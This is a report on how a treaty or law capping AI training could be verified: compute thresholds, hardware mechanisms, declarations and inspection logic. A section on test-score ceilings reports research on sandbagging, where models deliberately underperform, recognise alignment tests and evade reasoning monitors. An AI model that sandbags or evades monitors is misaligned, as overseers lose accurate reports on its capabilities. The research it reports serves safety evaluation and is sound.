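# Verifying that an AI developer has not trained a model above a capability limit: on-chip and off-chip mechanisms and their security tradeoffs

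## Who has to prove what, and to whom

Verifying AI training limits means confirming, from outside, that a developer has not built a model it promised not to build. The promise might be part of a national law or a treaty between states. Either would set a capability limit, a rule that nobody may train a model beyond a stated level of ability or a measurable proxy for it, such as the amount of computation used in training. People who propose such limits mostly want time to understand and prepare for more dangerous systems. But a developer that holds back while a rival continues falls behind, so neither is likely to hold back for long unless each can check on the other.

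A capability limit is harder to verify than most arms control agreements. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but an inspector standing beside a running computer can learn almost nothing about its calculations without special instruments. The records that would show whether a developer complied (the model, its training data and the code) are also what the developer most wants to keep from competitors.

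### Training, inference and the hardware for both

An AI model of the current kind consists mostly of numbers, its weights, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. Training is the process that sets those numbers. The computer runs a batch of examples through the model, measures how far the outputs fall from the desired ones, and works out for every weight which small change would reduce the error. That list of corrections, one per weight, is the gradient. The computer then applies it:

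new weights = old weights − (step size × gradient)

and starts again with the next batch, many thousands of times over. The total number of arithmetic operations in all of this is the training compute, which engineers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). Inference is the use of the finished model. A prompt goes in, an answer comes out, and the weights stay as they were.

Both kinds of work run on accelerators, chips that perform enormous numbers of multiplications in parallel. The most common are graphics processing units (GPUs). Operators mount accelerators in servers, stack the servers in racks and wire the racks together into a cluster. A data centre is a building that houses one or more clusters.

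A cluster usually has two networks, and the difference between them matters for verification. The frontend network connects the cluster to the outside world and carries prompts, answers and files. The backend network connects the accelerators to one another. In a common training setup, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and work on different examples, and all the groups must combine their gradients before any of them can take its next step. For a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes per number, one gradient is 200 gigabytes, and the groups exchange that much at every step. A prompt and answer totalling a thousand words are about six kilobytes, roughly thirty million times less.

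Inference also puts traffic on the backend network, because a large model may not fit on one chip, but that traffic can stay within a small group of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow link to everything else. The slow link can carry the word fragments of an answer but doesn't have enough bandwidth for gradients.

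### Prover, verifier and declaration

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) borrow two roles from computer security. The prover must show that it has complied, and can be a developer, a data-centre operator, or a state answering for the companies on its territory. The verifier is the party that must be convinced. In nuclear arms control, the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects as a third party, while the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other directly. The prover may be lying, and Scher and Thiergart assume it is a well-resourced government trying to defeat the checks, which is a far more demanding test than a company that reports carelessly.

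Verification ends with a finding and does not include sanctions or other penalties. However, if a prover refuses to cooperate, the verifier may presume the worst, as nuclear inspectors do.

The process starts with a declaration, in which the prover reports what chips it has and what it used them for. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes a simple version, in which AI companies would regularly report how much of their computing power goes to AI research, safety research and serving customers, and outside auditors would check the figures. Baker and colleagues have in mind much more detailed declarations, which include weights, training data, code and intermediate results. No developer would hand these to a rival, so Baker and colleagues want the tests to run on equipment that both sides have vetted and that releases little more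 than a verdict.

A developer cannot prove compliance just by declaring it. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), by the United Nations' scientific advisers, notes that European, American and Chinese rules already require developers to report on their systems, but that this reporting does not replace external verification.

Two standard tools from cryptography make a declaration harder to falsify. The first is the hash commitment. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint (256 bits, in one widely used version). Changing a single character of the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and finding a second file with the same fingerprint is meant to be infeasible. A developer can therefore give the verifier the fingerprint of today's training log and keep the log itself. If a dispute arises a year later, the verifier recomputes the fingerprint from the log and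 checks it against the original. A match shows that nobody has edited the log since, but not that the log was true in the first place, and much of the work in verification goes into establishing that. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes one way to do so for inference, in which a provider commits to a particular model and then supplies, with each answer, a mathematical proof that this model produced it.

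The second tool is the digital signature. The signer holds a private key, a secret number used to produce signatures, and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check them. A chip can also hold a private key and use it to sign a statement, called an attestation, about what it is and what software it is running. Attestations can be trusted only if the key stays secret. Scher and Thiergart identify key extraction as the main security problem for chips that report their own location, because anyone who extracts the key can forge the reports.

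### On-chip and off-chip mechanisms

An on-chip mechanism relies on features inside the AI chip. One such feature is secure boot, which lets the chip start only with system software that an approved party has signed. A verifier who trusts the chip therefore also knows what software controls it, and that software can keep and sign a log of the chip's work.

An off-chip mechanism uses a separate device to observe or constrain the chip from outside. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the current flowing into a GPU with a coil, which requires no support from the chip, and tested whether the pattern matched the work the operator had declared.

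Baker and colleagues expect on-chip features to eventually leave the smallest margin of error, because they are closest to the computation. But the verifier then has to trust hardware that the prover owns and that a supplier in a third country may have made. Some off-chip devices could be added to chips already in use, and each side could vet the devices for this one purpose, but they collect less information about the computation, so the verifier has to infer more.

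### The four questions

Whichever devices are used, the verifier has to answer four questions, which Baker and colleagues adapted from an International Atomic Energy Agency framework. Suppose a company declares a cluster of 20,000 chips and reports that it spent March using them to train one permitted model and serve customers.

1. Are the declared uses reported accurately? The verifier needs to know whether the training run really used the data, code and number of operations in the report, and really produced the model on file.
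2. Do the declared uses obey the rule? An honest report can describe a forbidden training run, so the verifier still has to compare the run with the limit, or test the model.
3. Did the declared chips do anything undeclared? In March, 20,000 chips have 14.9 million chip-hours between them. If the declared work explains 12 million, the verifier has to find out what happened in the other 2.9 million.
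4. Are there undeclared chips? The company, or its government, may have a second cluster in the same building or in another province.

If the answers are yes, yes, no and no, compliance follows logically, at least for activity on the scale the framework covers: thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Baker and colleagues left out smaller projects because checking them would require more precise methods and could extend to ordinary people's computers.

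Verifying a limit on training depends mostly on ruling out undeclared work and undeclared chips, because a developer can prove in detail how it trained one model and still have trained another. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) treats proving a negative as one of the basic challenges of the subject, because it requires an account of everything else that could have happened rather than the one good piece of evidence that a positive claim needs.

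In practice, the verifier's answer to each question is also uncertain. A prover who means to cheat will do so wherever detection is least likely, so the whole scheme is roughly as strong as its weakest part. If the verifier has a 95 per cent chance of catching a violation under three of the questions and a 20 per cent chance under the fourth, its overall chance is about 20 per cent, and improving the three good checks would be wasted effort. This rule is approximate, because small violations under several questions could add up to a large one. Baker and colleagues suggest setting stricter thresholds for each question to leave a margin.

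### How the field developed

 

*AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, dates the field to 2020, when researchers from AI companies, universities and think tanks called for using computer security, hardware and cryptography to make AI development checkable. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed a scheme aimed at large training runs. Chips would occasionally save snapshots of the weights in their memory, developers would keep records showing how training produced those snapshots, and authorities would track the chip supply so that nobody could gather a large number of chips unseen. Later writers credit Shavit in particular with the idea that a verifier could re-run selected parts of a declared computation.

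Three long overviews followed. Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the mechanisms they examined needed years of research, but that physical inspection could often substitute for missing technology. Harack and colleagues were more hopeful. They thought many agreements would need no speculative advances, and that rules on data centres could become verifiable within a few years, given serious effort. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, but expected that a determined prover could get around the on-chip and off-chip methods until much of the necessary research was done.

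By then some authors were drafting agreements that depended on such methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote one in which Washington and Beijing would head a group of countries that capped the size of training runs. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Lui (2026) writes in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* that the plan would first verify that data centres run only finished models, and turn to verified training later.

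Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that monitoring can reveal a breach but cannot give a state a reason to stay in the agreement as the balance of power shifts. Friedman also objects that both sides must still trust the initial declarations, the devices and the inspectors. This second objection applies to any such scheme, because verification lets both sides examine a smaller set of things instead of relying on a rival's word, but someone still has to carry out the examination.

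Shih, Song and colleagues are more cautious in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a Safe AI Forum paper from November 2026. They discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary, and call for further research and testing before the US and China settle on any arrangement.

### Where governments stand

By early December 2026, no report had surfaced of a government adopting or piloting a regime to verify a limit on training. In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The dialogue covers model testing and serious incidents but includes no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026).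 When the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI; *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) mentions no limit on training.

Baker and colleagues describe the closest government pilot, in which the UK AI Security Institute worked with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy technology, to run safety evaluations on hardware that keeps each party's data confidential. The pilot is relevant to whether a verifier can test a model without seeing its weights, but it does not address undeclared training.

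Engineering work has moved faster than diplomacy. Amodo reports that leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for pacing AI development. Amodo is building a pilot system that recomputes declared work on a rack of Nvidia chips. The startup Lucid Computing operates a testbed where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification mechanisms and publishes the results, including failures. None of this is ready for a treaty. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert who signs as David (in Somerville), concludes that a pause on training agreed today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. It says better tools would allow the data centres to switch back on.

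## Turning a capability limit into a rule that can be checked

An inspector has to know what counts as a violation, and no instrument can measure a model's capability directly from the machine that holds it. Weak and strong models are both stored as long lists of numbers, and what a model can do also depends on the instructions, tools and time that its users give it. In their draft of a treaty led by the United States and China, Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit training by the finished system's capabilities. But nobody can confidently predict those before training, so they limit compute, which is easier to define and measure.

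A workable rule has to limit something observable that tends to rise with capability. It can cap training compute or test scores, or ban the training of new models.

### A ceiling on training compute

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why regulators favour compute. Large training runs are hard to hide because they need buildings full of equipment and a lot of electricity. Governments can restrict access to the chips. Operations can be counted, unlike ideas or the quality of data. A developer can also estimate a run's compute in advance, so an authority can refuse permission before the run begins.

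For the language models now in use, engineers estimate it with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments it is trained on. For each token, training takes two operations per weight (one multiplication and one addition) to process the token, and about four more to calculate the corrections to the weights. A model with 100 billion weights therefore reaches 10²⁴ operations (FLOP) after training on about 1.7 trillion tokens.

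For models that use only some of their weights for each token, the formula's result depends on which weights are counted. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the weights in use gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the figure that Scher and colleagues report. Counting all of them gives a total 18 times as high. A treaty therefore has to specify the counting rule as well as the limit. Because chips can calculate at different levels of precision, the draft counts either the operations performed or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher.

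To see what a ceiling means for an inspector, it helps to convert it into chips and days. Suppose the ceiling is 10²⁴ FLOP and each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, about the speed of an Nvidia H100. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other, so assume they achieve 40 per cent of that speed:

10²⁴ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10⁹ chip-seconds, or about 29,000 chip-days

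A developer with 1,000 chips would need 29 days to reach the ceiling, and one with 100,000 chips would need about seven hours. A monthly inspection might catch the first developer while it was training the model but would probably miss the second.

In the earlier example, the verifier would have to account for more than 95 per cent of the company's chip time to rule out a single run of 10²⁴ FLOP. The company's 20,000 chips gave it 14.9 million chip-hours in March, and such a run would take about 700,000 of them, or 4.7 per cent. The 2.9 million chip-hours that the company could not explain would be enough for four such runs.

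### Thresholds in force and proposed

The compute thresholds now in law decide which developers have extra duties, and crossing one is legal. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model whose training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose a systemic risk. According to Ansari, its developer must then assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 starts at 10²⁶. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also cover frontier developers, as a guide listed in METR's *Notes* explains. (METR is an organisation that evaluates AI models.)

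The draft by Scher and colleagues does contain prohibitions, and it sets them much lower. The last column of the table uses the same assumptions about chips as the example above.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | What happens above it | Time for 100,000 chips to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft agreement, monitored training | 10²² | Developer needs approval in advance | 4 minutes |
| Draft agreement, further training of existing models | 10²³ | Banned | 42 minutes |
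| Draft agreement, all training | 10²⁴ | Banned | 7 hours |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Extra safety duties | 3 days |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | State safety law applies | 29 days |

The draft has a separate limit for existing models because 50 to 100 of them had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have published the weights of many of these, so a treaty can't stop people from using them, though it can still stop large modifications.

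A developer planning a training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to report it beforehand and give inspectors supervised access to all the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve in writing, and the code could use only techniques on an approved list. Developers would not have to report runs below 10²² FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose that threshold so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. They estimate that reaching it would take about a week on 16 H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025. That estimate assumes that the chips run at full rated speed, and at 40 per cent of that speed the run would take about 18 days.

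A numerical cap has a precedent in the 1974 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Scher and colleagues argue that a numerical limit avoids disputes over what words mean. But seismometers let each side estimate the size of the other's explosions from a distance, and nothing comparable exists for training. Ansari finds that the EU, US and UK have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves, and that none has an independent technical way to check them.

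Experts also disagree about whether to raise or lower the existing thresholds. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's to 10²⁶, because the compute used for leading models has grown so quickly. Anthropic wants American regulators to lower theirs to 10²⁵, because capable models now need less compute. Both trends are real, but growing efficiency is the bigger problem for a treaty meant to limit capability. It lets more capable models stay below a fixed threshold, whereas growth in compute brings more models above it.

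### Why compute drifts away from capability

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from fewer operations. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need about 10²³ in two years. In a little over four years it would need 10²², which the draft would let anyone use without telling the authorities. Progress can also come in jumps. In the same research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, accounts for a 7.2-fold saving by itself, or about two years of ordinary progress.

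Recent figures from Anthropic suggest that training efficiency already matters for current laws. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models released this year, including some that pushed the frontier forward, were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. McCandlish credits better algorithms with much of the recent improvement and says a threshold of 10²⁶ can miss strong models. Anthropic had supported that threshold in SB 53 as a starting point.

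*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, reports that the figure includes the later stages of training, and calls this bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. A reply points out that McCandlish said "most", so the largest Claude models may well have used more. Compute can still matter for the largest models even if much dangerous capability is available at smaller scales.

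Another sign of faster progress comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next token. Perplexity expresses this loss on another scale. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options.

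In November, OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models, measured on its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

Better algorithms are only one possible cause, because larger training runs also reduce loss. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied all the research accumulated in that time at once, along with more compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI measured the loss on a small amount of data, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Treaty drafters therefore cannot work out from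 the sevenfold figure how quickly to lower a compute ceiling, but it is a reason not to assume that the 2024 estimate of a threefold gain each year still holds.

Reinforcement learning widens the gap further. It comes after pretraining. The model attempts problems, and the training process adjusts the weights to make successful approaches more likely. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared the loss of several models with their scores on Anthropic's internal index of general capability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

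| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 is the best of the four at predicting text, but o3 is the most capable, and o1 scored more than 15 points higher than GPT-4o with no improvement in loss. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz interprets OpenAI's data similarly, arguing that pretraining hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all the progress in between came from later training and from the move to models that reason before answering.

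The compute ceiling in the draft includes reinforcement learning. But the table does not give the compute that each model used at that stage, so it cannot show how much capability each operation added. If an operation used for reinforcement learning adds more capability than one used for pretraining, two models with the same total compute can differ greatly in capability. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that capabilities began to improve faster at about the time that developers expanded reinforcement learning. In the same few months, developers also began to let models do more computation per answer, so the two effects are hard to separate.

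Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher model. The student can need much less compute than its teacher did, and under a rule applied to each training run separately, only the student's compute counts. Ansari lists distillation among the techniques that regulators cannot independently detect.

Finally, a model can become more useful without further training. Producing one token takes about two operations per weight, so a model with 100 billion weights needs about 10¹⁴ operations for a 500-token answer. If it first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, it needs about 100 times as many operations and may solve a much harder problem with the same weights. A limit on training does not restrict this extra computation. Scher and colleagues accept that the rise of reasoning models may weaken their approach. If a model is already dangerous in ordinary use, they write,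 governments would have to control inference too, which would require more invasive monitoring.

### What it costs to lower the ceiling

The usual reply is that a compute ceiling can be changed. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the treaty's technical body could lower a threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's governing council approved it, and the United States and China would each have a veto. The EU can also revise its threshold, but Ansari notes that the AI Act has no formula for doing so automatically.

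Lowering the compute ceiling makes verification harder. The company with 20,000 chips would need 4.7 per cent of a month's computing for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, about 0.5 per cent for 10²³, and about 0.05 per cent for 10²². As the ceiling falls, smaller accounting errors could hide a violation.

More places would also need monitoring. The draft requires governments to register and monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues point out that if efficiency keeps improving threefold each year, this threshold would have to fall at the same rate, reaching a single H100 in about two and a half years. Eventually ordinary consumer computers would be powerful enough to need monitoring, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and think would be wrong to attempt.

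They also propose slowing the gains in efficiency by restricting research on new training methods. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, and they would monitor them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. This would help the compute ceiling keep limiting capability, but it has serious drawbacks. Governments would be restricting what scientists may study, and the restrictions would be hard to verify because research ideas leave far less physical evidence than data centres.

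If research continues during the limit, another problem builds up, because developers keep discovering better methods that they are not allowed to use at full scale. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) calls this an overhang. If the limit ends, or a developer decides to break it, that developer can catch up very quickly. A rival might also steal the methods. The paper adds that almost every proposal for slowing AI has some version of this problem, and that the delay can still be worth having. But an overhang also shortens breakout time, the time a developer would need to pass the limit after deciding to do so, and setting a lower limit does not remove the overhang.

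### A ceiling on test scores

A rule could instead forbid any model that scores above a set level on agreed tests. This is closer to what the treaty is meant to limit, because a good test can detect gains from a better algorithm or a stronger teacher model, however little compute the developer used.

The main drawback of testing a finished model is that it can only find a violation after it has happened, and by then the developer may have made copies. Scher and colleagues argue that governments need to stop development before anyone has trained a dangerous system. Their draft partly addresses this by letting the technical body ask for snapshots of a model during monitored training and order a pause if it sees worrying abilities.

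Pretraining loss is one candidate for the score. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as a measure that developers could share and use in safety standards. Under his proposal, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross each one until they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that loss has remained a good measure while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

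*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but gives three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. First, loss does not account for reinforcement learning, so a loss-based limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Second, developers can raise the measured loss without weakening the model. Third, a limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of producing models that do not behave as intended. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its own reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

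Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much capability progress would continue under a loss ceiling. Among open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity, capability scores still rose 52 per cent as fast as those of the best open models overall, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 75 per cent. If that held for the leading companies, a loss ceiling could at most cut the speed of progress roughly in half. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially if a ceiling left developers with no other way to improve their models.

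The relationship between loss and capability is also poorly understood. The recent drop in OpenAI's loss did not come with a similar break in two broad indices of capability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

Larsen and colleagues still think a loss ceiling would be better than nothing. They believe an outside body could fairly easily build a shared dataset for testing every company. To counter manipulation, they would have technical auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out any abilities the company had hidden. But a loss ceiling that depends on these audits is no longer a simple number that anyone can check.

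### Why a low score proves little

The other option is to test what the model can do, for example whether it can write complex software or carry out AI research. These tests are much better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one, because a model may fail a task that it could do with a clearer question, the right tools or more time. Testers call this under-elicitation.

Test conditions can affect whether a test detects faster progress in capabilities. Epoch AI saw capabilities accelerate on other measures, but not on an index built from WeirdML, a coding test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests this may be because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted settings. A treaty body that relied on that test alone could have missed the acceleration.

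Scores can also overstate how useful a model is. METR found that the software's maintainers would not have accepted about half of recent AI agents' code changes that passed SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test. A limit based on that test might forbid a model that is less useful than its score suggests.

A ceiling would also change the incentives. Companies normally work hard to get high scores. Under a ceiling, a company that wanted to keep a model would want a low score and would have little reason to help the testers. The model might also deliberately score lower than it could, if it could tell that a high score would have consequences. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging.

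Some recent experiments looked at abilities that would make sandbagging easier. In one, published by METR in November 2026, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor had AI agents examine 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as intended) and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. A model that recognises what a test is for could change its behaviour to suit the test, although the experiment did not show models lowering their capability scores.

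Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers can check this text for signs that a model is holding back. This works only if the model has limited control over that text. METR measured how well four reasoning models followed instructions about how to write their reasoning, on tasks unlike those they had trained on. Their average success rate was 2.9 per cent, and extra training raised it to 8.8 per cent. Both rates are low, which is reassuring for now, but the increase took only a small amount of training.

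Earlier results on monitoring were mixed. In August 2025, METR researchers reported that Claude, GPT and Gemini models all struggled to evade monitors. Two months later, they reported that small models could learn to evade larger monitors, though harder hidden tasks were easier to detect. None of these experiments reproduces the situation under a treaty, in which a well-funded developer with full control of training might want its model to fail.

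It is difficult to show that a model falls short of a dangerous level, even when the developer cooperates. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any of its less capable models, automating research and development. Anthropic gave METR additional unpublished material, but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

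The evidence was not strong enough to support the claim, but that does not mean the models were dangerous. A verifier enforcing a test-score ceiling would need similar evidence, possibly from a government trying to mislead it, and might have to run the tests confidentially. In August, Anthropic published a longer report of 186 pages. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the report's most formal analysis concerns the risk that models act against their developers' intentions. The sections on automated research and on chemical and biological weapons, which are closer to what a capability limit would cover, are less formal.

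### A ban on new training

The simplest rule to state is a ban on training new models. Inspectors would only need to find out whether any training had taken place, not how much compute it had used or how capable the resulting model was. Reinforcement learning and distillation would both count as training because they change a model's weights. Using a more efficient algorithm would not make a run legal, because the ban would cover runs of any size.

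Such a ban still needs a definition of training. Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computation that optimises a model's parameters, whether it builds a new model or adjusts an old one. They exclude methods that do not change the parameters, so a ban based on their definition would allow developers to make existing models more useful through better prompts, better tools and more computation per answer.

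It would also forbid a lot of harmless work. Hospitals and carmakers train specialised models, and even a spellchecker may learn from data. Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI may be too broad for this reason. They would let the technical body make exceptions for self-driving cars, medical technology and other activities it considers safe. But for each exception, inspectors would have to confirm that the permitted training is what the developer says it is.

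A complete ban on training also cannot be enforced on every computer, so in practice it would apply only to training runs above a minimum size, making it a very low compute ceiling. It would be easiest to enforce in large data centres, where inspectors could look for signs of training or require inference-only facilities. Smaller training runs elsewhere would go undetected, and they would produce better models as algorithms improved.

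The draft by Scher and colleagues combines the different kinds of rule. It bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval for anything above 10²², and provides for tests of the models in between. Scher and colleagues want the tests to show how quickly algorithms are improving despite the restrictions, so that the technical body can adjust the compute thresholds. If a model trained with 10²³ FLOP does surprisingly well, that is good evidence that the ceiling is too high. Poor results are much weaker evidence that a higher ceiling would be safe, so the technical body would be unwise to raise it because of them.

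## Showing that no violation occurred versus showing that none was possible

Suppose a treaty sets the ceiling at 10²⁴ FLOP, and inspectors visit a site with 100,000 AI chips. They might conclude that the operator did not use the chips to train a model above the ceiling last month, or that the chips were incapable of such a training run. Scher and Thiergart treat these as the two main ways to clear a set of chips.

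A no-violation finding is the conclusion that no forbidden training took place during a stated period. It requires complete records. An out-of-reach finding is the conclusion that the prover could not have produced a forbidden model with the means available to it. It requires physical limits on the chips and assumptions about what anyone could achieve within those limits.

### The no-violation argument

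A no-violation finding follows if Baker and colleagues' four questions all have satisfactory answers, which serve as its premises:

1. The verifier knows about every group of chips large enough to matter.
2. The records account for those chips throughout the period, apart from a remainder too small for a forbidden run.
3. The records are true.
4. The work in the records obeys the limit.

The argument works by elimination. Computing power is finite, as *Verification for International AI Governance* points out, so the more the verifier can trace to permitted work, the less remains for anything else. At the 100,000-chip site, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take 0.9 per cent of a month's chip time, so to rule one out the verifier would have to account for more than 99 per cent of that time. The share it must account for rises as operators install more chips, according to *five counterintuitive insights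 from plan a*, a post by a co-author of the AI Futures Project's scenario.

The verifier has to check individual pieces of work, because records can be false even when their totals add up. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* expects that checking only aggregate figures, such as a model's total training compute, will be insufficient.

The count of chips is the weakest premise because even a perfect audit of the declared site will not reveal a second, undeclared cluster. The verifier can test the other three premises by examining something it already has, such as a log or a model.

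### The out-of-reach argument

An out-of-reach finding has three premises, and starts from the same count:

1. The verifier knows about every group of chips large enough to matter.
2. Physical limits restrict those chips, and the prover cannot remove the limits and finish a forbidden run before the verifier notices and responds.
3. Within the limits, no training method available to the prover could produce a forbidden model in the time that the finding covers.

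The limits might cap how fast chips exchange data, erase their memory at intervals, or stop them from working without a current licence. A simpler limit allows only a few chips in one place, and the third premise can then be checked mostly by arithmetic. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, whatever algorithm they ran.

Some proposals limit processing speed directly. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, two of which would ban both training above 10²⁷ FLOP and processing speeds above a set limit. Miotti's speed limit is 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, and a machine running at that speed without pause would take just over three years to reach the training limit. Aguirre's is 10²⁰ FLOP per second, which would shorten the time to about 116 days. Both figures assume that the developer cannot combine several such machines.

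Limits on communication depend on a much bigger assumption, that researchers won't find training methods that move less data between chips. In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, Clymer thinks sufficiently strict measures would probably make training impractical with current algorithms, and guesses that developers would need at least a year to find new ones. If AI systems were already doing research very quickly, Clymer sees no fundamental reason the measures would have to keep working.

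The assumption about training methods is therefore the weakest premise when the limits work by restricting communication, because inspectors can confirm that a cable is missing but not that nobody will invent a way to train without it. In exchange, the verifier can tolerate messier records. Scher and Thiergart note that chips often perform more operations than a declared task needs, which leaves slack in any account of how their time was used. That slack matters much less if the group of chips cannot take part in a large run.

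### Four cases

If a verifier could show that none of a country's chips were capable of forbidden training at any time in March, it would also have shown that no forbidden training happened in March. In practice, a finding that violations were impossible will cover only the chips the verifier knows about, and only the time since the limits were installed. A developer could train a forbidden model in March, accept strict limits in June and pass every inspection from then on. Conversely, showing that no violation occurred does not show that none is possible, because a developer that obeyed the rule all year may still be able to break it tomorrow.

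The table applies both findings to four situations.

| Situation | No-violation finding | Out-of-reach finding | What the verifier could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotless records at a site that could pass the limit within hours | Correct | Wrong | A sudden breach |
| Declared chips that cannot train at scale, and an uncounted cluster elsewhere | Correct only for the declared sites | Correct only for the declared sites | A forbidden model trained in secret |
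| A more efficient algorithm makes the limit obsolete | Correct | Correct for the compute limit, wrong for the capability | A legal model that is as capable as the forbidden ones |
| The prover steals a model or receives one from an ally | Correct | Correct | A forbidden model that the prover never trained |

An uncounted cluster defeats both arguments, because both depend on the same count. Stricter limits at declared sites do not help, and a slowdown can even give a cheat more time. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) assumes that an evader could spend up to 740 days on one model while the treaty held everyone else back, and finds that even shorter periods would be enough to train near the frontier. Records for a single month therefore provide little evidence about a patient violator, and the verifier needs unbroken records covering years.

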